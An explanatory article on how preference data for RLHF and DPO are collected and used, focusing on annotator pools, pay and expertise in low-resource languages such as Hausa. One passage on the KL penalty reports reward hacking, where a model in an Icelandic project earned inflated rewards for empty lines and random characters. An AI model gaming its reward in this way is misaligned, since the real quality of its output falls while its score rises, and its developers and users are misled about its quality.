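# Preference data for RLHF and DPO in languages with few expert annotators

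## How comparisons between answers train a language model

Preference data are records of people's choices between answers written by a language model. A person called an annotator reads a question and two answers, then marks the better or safer one. Developers train chat models on many thousands of such choices, mostly by one of two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the annotators' choices, and the chat model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the choices, without a second model to score answers.

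Before the method was used for chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. OpenAI then applied the method to a language model, InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. DPO followed a year later. Today preference training is one part of post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to continue web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes two other parts, imitation of example answers and practice on problems whose solutions a program can check. Language models acting as judges now supply many of the preference labels, though according to Lambert the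 leading laboratories still treat human preference data as an advantage over their competitors.

Much less preference data exists outside a few languages. InstructGPT's training data were more than 96% English, and *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent" in many languages. A low-resource language is one with little text, few datasets or few available annotators for AI training, however many people speak it. Hausa is low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Norwegian Bokmål, with about 5 million speakers, is low-resource for post-training. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) chose it for the case study in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* because researchers had already trained several Norwegian models on text, but nobody had written an instruction dataset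 by hand.

The annotator pool is everyone whose judgments enter one dataset. InstructGPT's pool was about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the model follows the stated preferences of those contractors and of the researchers, rather than "human values" in general. A pool is thin if it has few annotators or if a few of them supply most of the judgments.

### One comparison

Suppose a parent asks a chat model, in Hausa, how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish two-year-old. The developer samples two answers (the model picks its words with some randomness, so one prompt yields different answers). Answer A bases the dose on the child's weight and includes a reminder to check the strength printed on the bottle, but its Hausa is rather stiff. Answer B reads like advice from a neighbour, but the dose it gives, measured in kitchen spoons, is too high. A Hausa-speaking nurse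 picks A, and the developer stores the prompt with A as "chosen" and B as "rejected". This record, called a preference pair, does not include the nurse's reason for the choice.

The nurse needed language expertise to read both answers as a Hausa speaker would, and subject expertise to see what was wrong with the spoons. A fluent speaker who knows nothing about doses might well have picked B. A paediatrician who works through machine translation would notice the problem with the dose but miss how the answer sounds, or whether a parent would understand it. A preference pair combines both judgments in a single choice. Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025), in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, separated them when evaluating summaries of court rulings. An attorney gave each summary one score from 1 to 5 as a legal text and another for its Icelandic.

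Scoring each answer out of five would provide more information than comparing answers, if annotators could score consistently. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested how the two formats affected learning when exact scores from the simulator replaced human judgments. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the scores varied so much, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. Comparisons also avoid differences in how annotators use the scale, since one annotator's 4 is another's 3, but the same person judges both answers in a pair. Some developers still collect ratings and make pairs from them afterwards. Lambert recounts that the developers of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-made labels, paired the top-rated answer to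 each prompt with a random lower-rated one.

### What the annotator may say

Developers give annotators written guidelines, which can determine the label. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished model. The same annotator could therefore prefer a frank answer to a dangerous request under the first instruction and reject it under the second.

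Harm was hard to define in instructions for annotators. Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output gives harmful advice or denigrates a protected class. To answer these, annotators still need to recognise an unsafe dose or a local slur on sight.

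When people could not pick a winner between two clips, Christiano and colleagues let them mark the clips as equally good, which counted half for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the dataset. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a choice of left, right or equal does not record how much better the winner was. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties, but developers commonly reduce the result to a binary label before training. The usual DPO loss also does not account for ties, a gap that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses.

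The judgment "both are bad" fits the format worst. If both answers recommend an overdose for the child, one slight and one severe, a forced choice makes the slight overdose the "chosen" answer, and training makes it more probable relative to the other. Lambert notes that a chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown and need not be correct, and that a model can still learn something from such a pair. But a developer who wants to know that both answers were dangerous has to record that separately.

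### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a number for any answer the model might write, including answers that no annotator has seen. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and the probability that an annotator picks A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

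The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out one number for a prompt and an answer instead of a next word. It learns from preference pairs by lowering this loss, averaged over the dataset:

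loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer 1 point below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its result. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and no score below which an answer counts as unsafe. For example, it can rank two answers that both recommend an overdose without any sign that both doses are too high.

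The formula also treats all choices as noisy readings of one shared scale of quality. Christiano and colleagues added an assumption that the annotator has a 10% chance of answering at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This accounts only for random error. If most annotators mistake fluent Hausa for sound medicine, their errors favor the same kind of answer, and the reward model learns that bias as it would any other preference.

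The number of pairs in a preference dataset can overstate the number of separate judgments, because one person's ranking of the answers to one prompt can produce many pairs. To save time, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to rank between 4 and 9 answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass (it learned the particular examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones), because pairs from the same ranking were strongly correlated. They instead kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

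To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training set with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The drop of 2.8 percentage points is small, but one company had screened all the annotators for the same mostly English job.

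### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The chat model now writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No annotator takes part in this step. The aim is to maximise the average, over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes, of

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term grows as the model moves away from the starting model. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

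A large model can quickly discover answers that the reward model overrates, so its score rises while its real quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Samuel and colleagues give the KL penalty as the most common remedy. In early runs of the Icelandic project by Harðarson and colleagues, the model received inflated rewards for strings of empty lines, random characters and broken-off word endings. Training became much more stable once the team rescaled the rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

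The penalty works because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. However, the penalty also keeps the trained model close to the starting model's behavior, which is a drawback where the starting model writes poorly.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best possible model is

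π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it up or down according to the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every answer that anyone could write to the prompt, which makes it hopeless to compute in practice. But the equation can also run backwards and give the reward in terms of the model:

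r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model. Write "log-ratio" for log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), and it reads

loss = −log σ( β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected] )

In the Hausa example, partway through training with β at 0.1, the chosen answer A has a log-ratio of +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times its original probability. The rejected answer B has a log-ratio of −3 and has fallen to about a twentieth of its original probability. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, which makes the loss about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero. The training step raises A's probability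 and lowers B's a little further.

If the annotator is instead the fluent speaker who missed the dosage error and picked B, the bracketed term is −5 and the loss is about 0.97, even though the answers and the model are the same. The training step then pushes the model in the opposite direction, towards the answer with the overdose.

A reversed pair also has a stronger effect on training than the same pair labelled correctly. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, a pair gets more weight the more strongly the model favours the answer labelled worse. In this example, the correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.38 and the reversed pair 0.62, about 1.6 times as much. The weighting concentrates training on what the model still gets wrong, and in their experiments a version without it could make the model degenerate, but it depends on the labels being right. How much one reversed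 pair changes the finished model then depends on how many correctly labelled pairs accompany it.

All these figures depend on β. Dang and colleagues used 0.5 for DPO, and at that value the same log-ratios give losses of 0.08 with the correct label and 2.58 with the reversed one. Raw losses are therefore not comparable between studies that use different values of β.

DPO is an offline method that trains on a fixed file of pairs. RLHF is usually online, with new answers generated and scored throughout training. DPO needs less computing power because the developer neither keeps a reward model in memory nor generates text during training. Lambert reports that, for both methods, the best pairs come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, so a file of pairs becomes less useful as models change. Commercial buyers deal with this by ordering data in weekly batches. Lambert's example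 of a smaller contract runs for about six weeks and costs about $500,000. In a language with a dozen qualified annotators, it would be hard to repeat that work for each new model.

### Agreement beyond chance

A developer with no answer key can check whether annotators give the same label to the same item. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. The raw percentage needs to be compared with how often annotators would agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose the better of two answers will agree half the time. On questions of harm, chance agreement is often far higher, because most answers are harmless and two careless annotators can agree by flagging almost nothing.

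Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, takes the baseline out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 answers, each flags 10 as harmful, and they agree on 86. By chance, both would flag an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Neither annotator flagged 83 of the answers, both flagged 3, and only one flagged the other 14, so they agreed on 3 of the 17 answers that at least one of them considered harmful.

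Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and is about 0.23 in this example. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, even when some labelled only part of the data, and on a rating scale it can treat 1 against 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 against 5.

Both figures measure consistency between annotators. Two fluent speakers who overlook the same overdoses can agree perfectly, and a low figure can come from carelessness, vague guidelines or real differences in values between careful readers. Computing either figure requires at least two people to label the same items, so a project with only one qualified annotator cannot do it.

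## Who judges: what dataset records and annotators' accounts show

Few developers publish enough about their annotators for a reader to tell whether anyone like the Hausa-speaking nurse was among them. Usable records exist for six preference datasets: the first two, described by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022; two judged by volunteers and research participants; and the two most recent, from NVIDIA and Meta. These are a small and probably unrepresentative part of what companies collect. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes good human feedback data as expensive to create and often proprietary. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors. The annotators behind commercial chat models may be better or worse qualified than those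 behind the published datasets, and outsiders have little means of telling.

### The first two pools

OpenAI found InstructGPT's annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared both with its researchers' labels. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. Ouyang and colleagues give soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6, and acknowledge that the final choice of annotators was subjective.

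Such a test favours people who see harm roughly as the researchers do. The researchers must also be able to label the test items themselves, so a laboratory with no Hausa speaker on its staff could not run it in Hausa. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers to evaluate finished models, and did not give them the test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, a little more than the 72.6% among the screened annotators. These figures are no evidence that screening made annotators more consistent, but the two groups did different work, so it may still have helped.

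Nineteen annotators answered an anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The pool therefore probably included native speakers of Tagalog and Bengali who judged mostly English text. A language classifier labelled 96% of the data as English, but Ouyang and colleagues suspect the true share was 99% or more. Even at 96%, only about 4,000 of roughly 110,000 items were in other languages, of which there were at least 20.

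Anthropic's annotators were all American. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how they chatted with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. They picked the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in red-teaming, where they tried to draw out harmful output. Most came from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and held its "master" qualification. When Anthropic looked for its most prolific workers, it found that about 20 people had supplied around 80% of the data. If that share held throughout the finished dataset of about 162,000 comparisons, those 20 people made an average of about 6,500 each.

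Anthropic vetted these workers by reading their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well, but did not filter them on the quality of their choices. When its researchers checked afterwards, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. Annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Anthropic had not expected them to do much fact-checking, but annotators who don't open links are also unlikely to check claims that take more effort to verify, such as a drug dose.

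Anthropic also tried general and international MTurk workers and found their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It is unclear from the trial how much of the difference came from location and how much from the missing qualification. Anthropic still continued with workers in the United States.

The total number of contributors is uncertain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists 115 annotators for the helpful-and-harmless data. However, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about a related Anthropic project, reports 324 red-team members, of whom exactly 115 answered a demographic survey. The figure of 115 annotators may therefore be a count of survey respondents. In that project too, a prolific minority produced most of the data. Anthropic paid $20 an hour on Upwork and estimated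 that it paid at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour on MTurk.

### Volunteers and research participants

LAION, a German nonprofit, started OpenAssistant in 2022 to give researchers feedback data that anyone could use. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, or about 34 ratings per volunteer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts English at 50% of the dataset, German at 20% and Spanish at 10%, leaving 20% for the other 32 languages combined. Zhang and colleagues call the dataset predominantly English and Spanish. The two descriptions differ on German, but under either one, most of the 35 languages have very little data.

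Volunteers cost nothing per judgment, but a project has less control over who takes part and how carefully they work. Wang and colleagues, who were presenting a rival dataset, attribute the low quality of OpenAssistant's and Anthropic's data to weak models and limited checks on annotators.

PRISM, a dataset of judgments from 1,500 people in 75 countries, links every rating to the rater's pseudonymous profile. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents it as a way to study disagreement between cultures. The organisers recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they matched two samples of 300 people, one in the United Kingdom and one in the United States, to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant completed a survey and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, then held conversations and scored the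 answers. The median participant made 19 comparisons.

All the participants spoke English, and only about 1% of the comparisons are in another language. A participant from Kenya would therefore record a Kenyan's opinion of an English answer. This is useful for learning whether values differ between countries, but not whether a Swahili answer reads naturally or contains a dangerous mistranslation.

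### What NVIDIA and Meta disclosed

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. About a fifth of the comparisons, 8,063, are in 13 languages other than English. NVIDIA set each language's share in proportion to its presence in ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual comparisons. Indonesian, the national language of more than 270 million people, makes up 2.1%, or about 170 comparisons. Arabic is missing, as are all the languages of Africa and South Asia.

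NVIDIA's suppliers did have people in those regions. Of the annotators who judged computer code, 19.9% lived in India and 15.4% in Egypt. In the multilingual pool, 0.2% lived in India and none in Egypt. Small numbers of multilingual annotators lived in Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania, and presumably judged one of the 13 languages. Even with a large international workforce, a dataset can leave out the languages that many annotators speak at home, because the developer bought judgments in other languages.

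Annotators also had to meet either a subject requirement or a language requirement, but not both. Those for science and engineering needed a relevant degree, those for code needed software experience, and those for the multilingual part needed fluency. The multilingual annotators had to skip tasks that involved non-trivial code, and all annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and requests for unsafe content. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators would have skipped the question about paracetamol syrup without comparing the answers.

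Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. A vendor hired 3,603 annotators: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that annotators outside India were native speakers of the language they judged. In India, they assigned each annotator to Hindi or English, whichever the annotator knew better, which gives less assurance that the Hindi comparisons came from native speakers.

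Every annotator began with ten practice tasks, including attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Meta removed more than 350 people who failed several quality checks. These checks catch annotators who aren't reading, but an attentive annotator who can't recognise an overdose would still pass. Meta told annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences, so it wasn't asking for expert judgment. The instructions for generating Meta's own prompts excluded physical and mental health, hate speech, politics and misinformation. The dataset therefore has no planned coverage of these subjects, although annotators could raise some of them in the prompts they wrote themselves.

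The table compares the six pools. Where a developer published totals but no figure per person, the average is the number of judgments divided by the number of people, which does not show how unevenly they shared the work.

| Dataset | Annotators | Languages covered | Screening | Pay | Judgments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | About 40; nationalities known only for 19 survey respondents | English, at least 96% | Test against researchers' labels | Amount not reported; 17 of 19 respondents called it fair | About 1,280 ranked prompts on average |
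| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | United States; total unclear; about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data | English | Qualification on MTurk; spot checks of writing | At least California's minimum wage in the related red-teaming project | About 6,500 for the top 20, if their share held |
| OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues | More than 13,500 worldwide | 35, mostly English with German or Spanish | Open to volunteers | None | About 34 ratings on average |
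| PRISM, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | 1,500 from 75 countries | English, about 99% | English speakers; census quotas for two samples | Paid participation through Prolific | Median 19 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | More than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions; headcount per language not reported | English and 13 others | Degree, work experience or fluency, depending on the task | Hourly amount not reported; at least the local minimum wage for multilingual work | About 19 to 32 on average |
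| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 in five countries | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | Language check, practice tasks and attention tests | $28 to $90 an hour; rates per country not reported | Median 67 |

The missing headcounts matter most for the smaller languages. NVIDIA published the share of multilingual annotators living in each country, which was 1.9% for Indonesia. Even if all 6,400 annotators had worked on the multilingual part, only about 120 would have lived there. The real number must be lower because most of the dataset is in English, but a reader can't calculate it.

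Annotators still needed English to judge responses in other languages. Meta gave its instructions in English, and annotators explained their choices in English so that the vendor could audit them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent people who speak no English, and suspect that the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education. In India, where they wanted to match the education of people who use generative AI, about 82% of the annotators had completed a post-secondary degree or at least begun a graduate one. HelpSteer3-Preference also required annotators to justify each preference in 10 to 50 English words. Requiring English makes central auditing possible, but it excludes Hausa speakers who know no English, however well they might judge responses in Hausa.

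### One to five people for a language

Figures for a whole dataset don't show how many people contributed in each language. Cohere's Aya project published figures for 65 languages, though its data are not preference pairs. Its volunteers wrote questions with example answers for a model to imitate, and corrected other people's examples. The data still show what happens when an organiser recruits volunteers across many languages at once. *Aya Model* (2024) gives a total of 2,997 participants from 110 countries.

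*Aya Dataset* (2024) reports a median of 15 annotators per language. An even split would have given each language about 46, but some attracted more than 80. In 12 languages, the five most active people contributed every example. Zulu has more than 10 million native speakers and Sindhi has around 30 million, but in each language a single person did all the writing and correcting.

With so few contributors, one person's misunderstanding can affect a large part of the data. Someone who contributed 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Standard Arabic copied passages of text as prompts, instead of writing questions, and gave their continuations as answers. English had 130 contributors, which limited the damage one person's habit could do, but in a language with five contributors it could become the usual style. Similarly, in preference labels, one annotator's habit of choosing the longer or more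 formal answer could be mistaken for the preference of all speakers.

Aya's quality control also depended on having enough contributors, because they rated one another's work within each language, which requires at least two active people. On average, people contributed on five days of the year-long project. Aya set no quotas, so its figures reflect who had the time and inclination to help, and a developer who paid annotators might get a different distribution.

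Participation across languages did not simply follow size or wealth. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, received 14,597 examples, more than any other language, and they were among the most evenly spread among contributors. Tamil and Nepali also had broad participation. English had the most contributors, 130, but it was a second language for 95 of them. Kurdish, with tens of millions of speakers, received only 79 examples. Recruitment can evidently produce a broad pool of contributors for a language with few AI datasets, but an open invitation did not do so reliably, even with what the organisers call rigorous outreach.

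### Why millions of speakers yield few annotators

Speakers can work on a dataset only if the company buying the data recruits where they live. Anthropic hired in one country for its helpful-and-harmless data, and Meta hired in five. If most speakers of a language live elsewhere, such projects can at best reach emigrants, who may no longer know which medicines a village shop sells or which insult became common last year. NVIDIA's record shows that it recruited more widely, but few annotators in the countries it reached worked in those countries' main languages.

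The buyer also sets pay according to location. Scale AI based pay for HelpSteer3-Preference partly on regional living costs, and Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part, promised at least the local minimum wage. Pay adjusted this way can be very low in poorer countries. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan data worker under the name Grace, who earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. She worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that supplied people to train Meta's AI systems. At 22 shifts a month, she would have earned about $1.30 an hour, less than a twentieth of the lowest rate in Community Alignment.

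Meta was the client in both cases, but the jobs may have had little in common. Sama's work included AI for smart glasses, and Grace may never have compared two chatbot answers. Her pay still shows what a data worker with more than ten years at one company could earn in Nairobi in 2026. Interviews can't measure label accuracy, so they don't show whether low pay produces worse data. Anthropic's experience provides only a little evidence on this question. It found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on MTurk, where it paid by the task, but MTurk workers were faster and produced about 80% of the data.

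Even decently paid projects rarely offer lasting work. Meta's two rounds of data collection for Community Alignment took less than four weeks in the spring of 2025 and less than three in the autumn. Anthropic's researchers thought their annotators had probably improved as the project went on, which is a reason to keep the same people. But a company that collects Hausa data for one month a year can't count on rehiring the previous year's annotators.

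Longer employment can end just as suddenly. In April 2026 Sama announced that it was making more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant after Meta ended its contract there, and a pool of experienced people broke up within weeks. Two months earlier, a Swedish newspaper had reported that Meta's glasses captured intimate recordings. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the day of that report, and that colleagues believed Sama lost the contract because of it. Meta and Sama did not respond to Arends's requests for comment.

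Outsourcing makes such losses hard for developers to see. Arends cites a March 2026 report in which SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted at least 30 intermediary companies doing data work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some employ their workers, and others treat them as independent contractors and pay by the task. An intermediary may pass contracts on to a subsidiary in another country. A developer that buys judgments through this chain may receive the labels without learning how many people made them, or whether two people made most of them.

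Requiring professional expertise narrows the supply of annotators further. Nursing schools in Nigeria teach in English, so a Hausa-speaking nurse may know the drug names and dosage rules in English but seldom write about them in Hausa. The buyer also has to compete with the hospital for the nurse's time, and can offer only a few weeks of work. Higher pay would help. Community Alignment paid more to annotators with more education, and recruited many graduates. But if only a handful of paediatricians who speak a language are willing to label data, a vendor can't quickly train more.

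Safety work also exposes annotators to threats, abuse or descriptions of self-harm, often many times in a shift. A large pool can spread this material across many people, but if only five people judge everything in a language, each reads about a fifth of it, or more if several of them must label the same items. Workers may not trust the support their employer provides. Sama offered counselling to the people it laid off, but Grace told Arends that the counsellors spent their lunch breaks with senior managers.

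Developers can protect annotators by removing dangerous prompts in advance. NVIDIA filtered out harmful and illegal content before annotation, and Wang and colleagues cited this as the reason they foresaw no particular risk to the annotators. This is sensible for a dataset about general helpfulness, but in a language with no other preference data, it leaves the developer with no human judgments on how the model should answer a dangerous request.

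## Who can judge a harmful answer: studies of agreement between annotators

The Hausa-speaking nurse who rejected the dose measured in kitchen spoons could both read the answer and check it. Developers would save a lot of money if one of those skills were enough, since fluent speakers are easier to hire than those who also have medical training. Studies of agreement partly test whether one skill is enough. Researchers give the same items to people who differ in a known way, such as training, dialect or political beliefs, and compare their labels.

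### Five steps in one judgment

An annotator has to do five things to label an answer harmful or harmless, though they may take only a few seconds. She has to understand the wording and recognise what it refers to, such as a household spoon or a nickname for an ethnic group. She has to know whether the content is true or, if it gives instructions for hurting someone, whether they would work. Then she has to foresee what a reader would do with the answer and apply the developer's policy, which defines what counts as harm.

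Suppose the feverish child weighs 12 kg and the family's syrup contains 120 mg of paracetamol per 5 ml. A common upper limit for a single dose is 15 mg per kilogram, which for this child is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml. The answer, in warm and idiomatic Hausa, recommends two large kitchen spoons. At 15 ml each, they hold 720 mg, four times the limit. If a translation system renders the Hausa for a large spoon as "teaspoon", the dose appears to be 10 ml, or 240 mg, which is only a third over the limit.

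Four people now judge this answer, two in Hausa and two in the English translation.

| Step | Doctor who speaks Hausa | Lay Hausa speaker | Doctor reading the translation | Lay person reading the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the wording | Understands it | Understands it | Reads "teaspoon" | Reads "teaspoon" |
| Recognise the reference | May not know which spoons a village family owns | Pictures the right spoon | Pictures the wrong spoon | Pictures the wrong spoon |
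| Know whether the content is true | Works out the overdose | Does not know the safe dose | Knows the safe dose but checks the wrong amount | Does not know the safe dose |
| Foresee the effect | May underestimate how literally a parent will follow it | Knows a parent would trust the tone, but not what the dose would do | Expects little harm and cannot hear how persuasive the Hausa is | Can only guess |
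| Apply the policy | May flag any dose from a chatbot, even a correct one | Passes it as helpful advice | May pass it as a minor error | May flag anything medical |

The lay speaker and the doctor with the translation could both pass the answer for unrelated reasons, and their labels would still count as agreement. The person with neither skill might flag it only because it mentions medicine and a child. That label would be right, but the same rule would also flag the correct answer in stiff Hausa, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two answers.

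The language skills and the expertise can come from different people. If the lay speaker tells the doctor which spoon the answer means, the doctor can work out the dose. A team needs more time per answer than one person with both skills, such as the attorney who scored the Icelandic court summaries, but a developer could choose from far more people.

### Physicians grading health answers

OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench, its 2025 test of how well chat models answer health questions. The physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical test. In a separate check, 186 physicians marked whether responses met any of 34 shared criteria, such as referring emergencies and asking for missing context.

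Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 marks from this check. A case is one response paired with one criterion, and exactly two physicians marked 94% of cases. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, even though each was answering a yes-or-no question about a single criterion. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, if one treats every case as having two graders.

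The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. A separate panel process had tagged some of the prompts for uncertainty. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases with no tagged uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer. They split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out something they needed, as when a question about syrup doesn't give the child's weight or the syrup's strength. Still, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

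Borgohain and Mariathas also conclude that physicians agree on clearly good or bad responses and disagree on borderline ones. This is partly a result of their method, because they measured quality with the same marks they used to measure agreement. The overall figures do not isolate errors such as a fourfold overdose, which any physician would plausibly reject.

HealthBench had no lay graders in this comparison, so it cannot show how much worse non-physicians would have done. It also provides little evidence about whether a doctor's specialty matters. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect when physicians graded cases within their own field, but they had to infer each physician's field from the cases OpenAI had assigned, and they consider the test too weak to rule out an effect.

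The way a benchmark adds up expert judgments can also hide a harm that every expert saw. HealthBench weights its criteria from −10 to +10, so good content in one part of a response can make up for bad content in another. An answer that recommends an overdose could recover some of the lost points with sensible advice about fluids and rest. *ClinConsensus* uses a threshold that a response must meet across its criteria together. Its cases are specific to China, while it describes HealthBench's conversations as broad and globally framed.

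Researchers also reuse expert grades from earlier projects. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's physician grades to check an automated grader before applying it to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. If the original physicians shared a blind spot, projects that reuse their grades can inherit it.

### Safety staff against a crowd

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) allows a direct comparison of expert and lay labels on 350 English conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A group of 123 people in the United States rated every conversation on 16 safety questions, and the researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work. A member of Google's trust and safety staff also labelled each conversation, and five colleagues verified the label.

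The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert saw harm and the crowd did not, while the reverse happened in only 4%. If the experts were right, an ordinary crowd would miss a lot of harm.

However, a majority vote makes a crowd look more lenient than its members are. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any safety question, and about a third of all ratings were unsafe. If 45 of the remaining 104 raters saw harm and the others did not, the majority label was still "safe". Some of the 30% may be conversations where a large minority agreed with the expert.

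These experts wrote the guidelines for raters and oversaw safety evaluations, so their expertise was in applying the policy rather than in medicine. Only about 7% of the conversations, some 25, concerned medicine. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that lay people miss factual dangers, and better evidence that people who know a company's rules apply them more strictly than people who don't.

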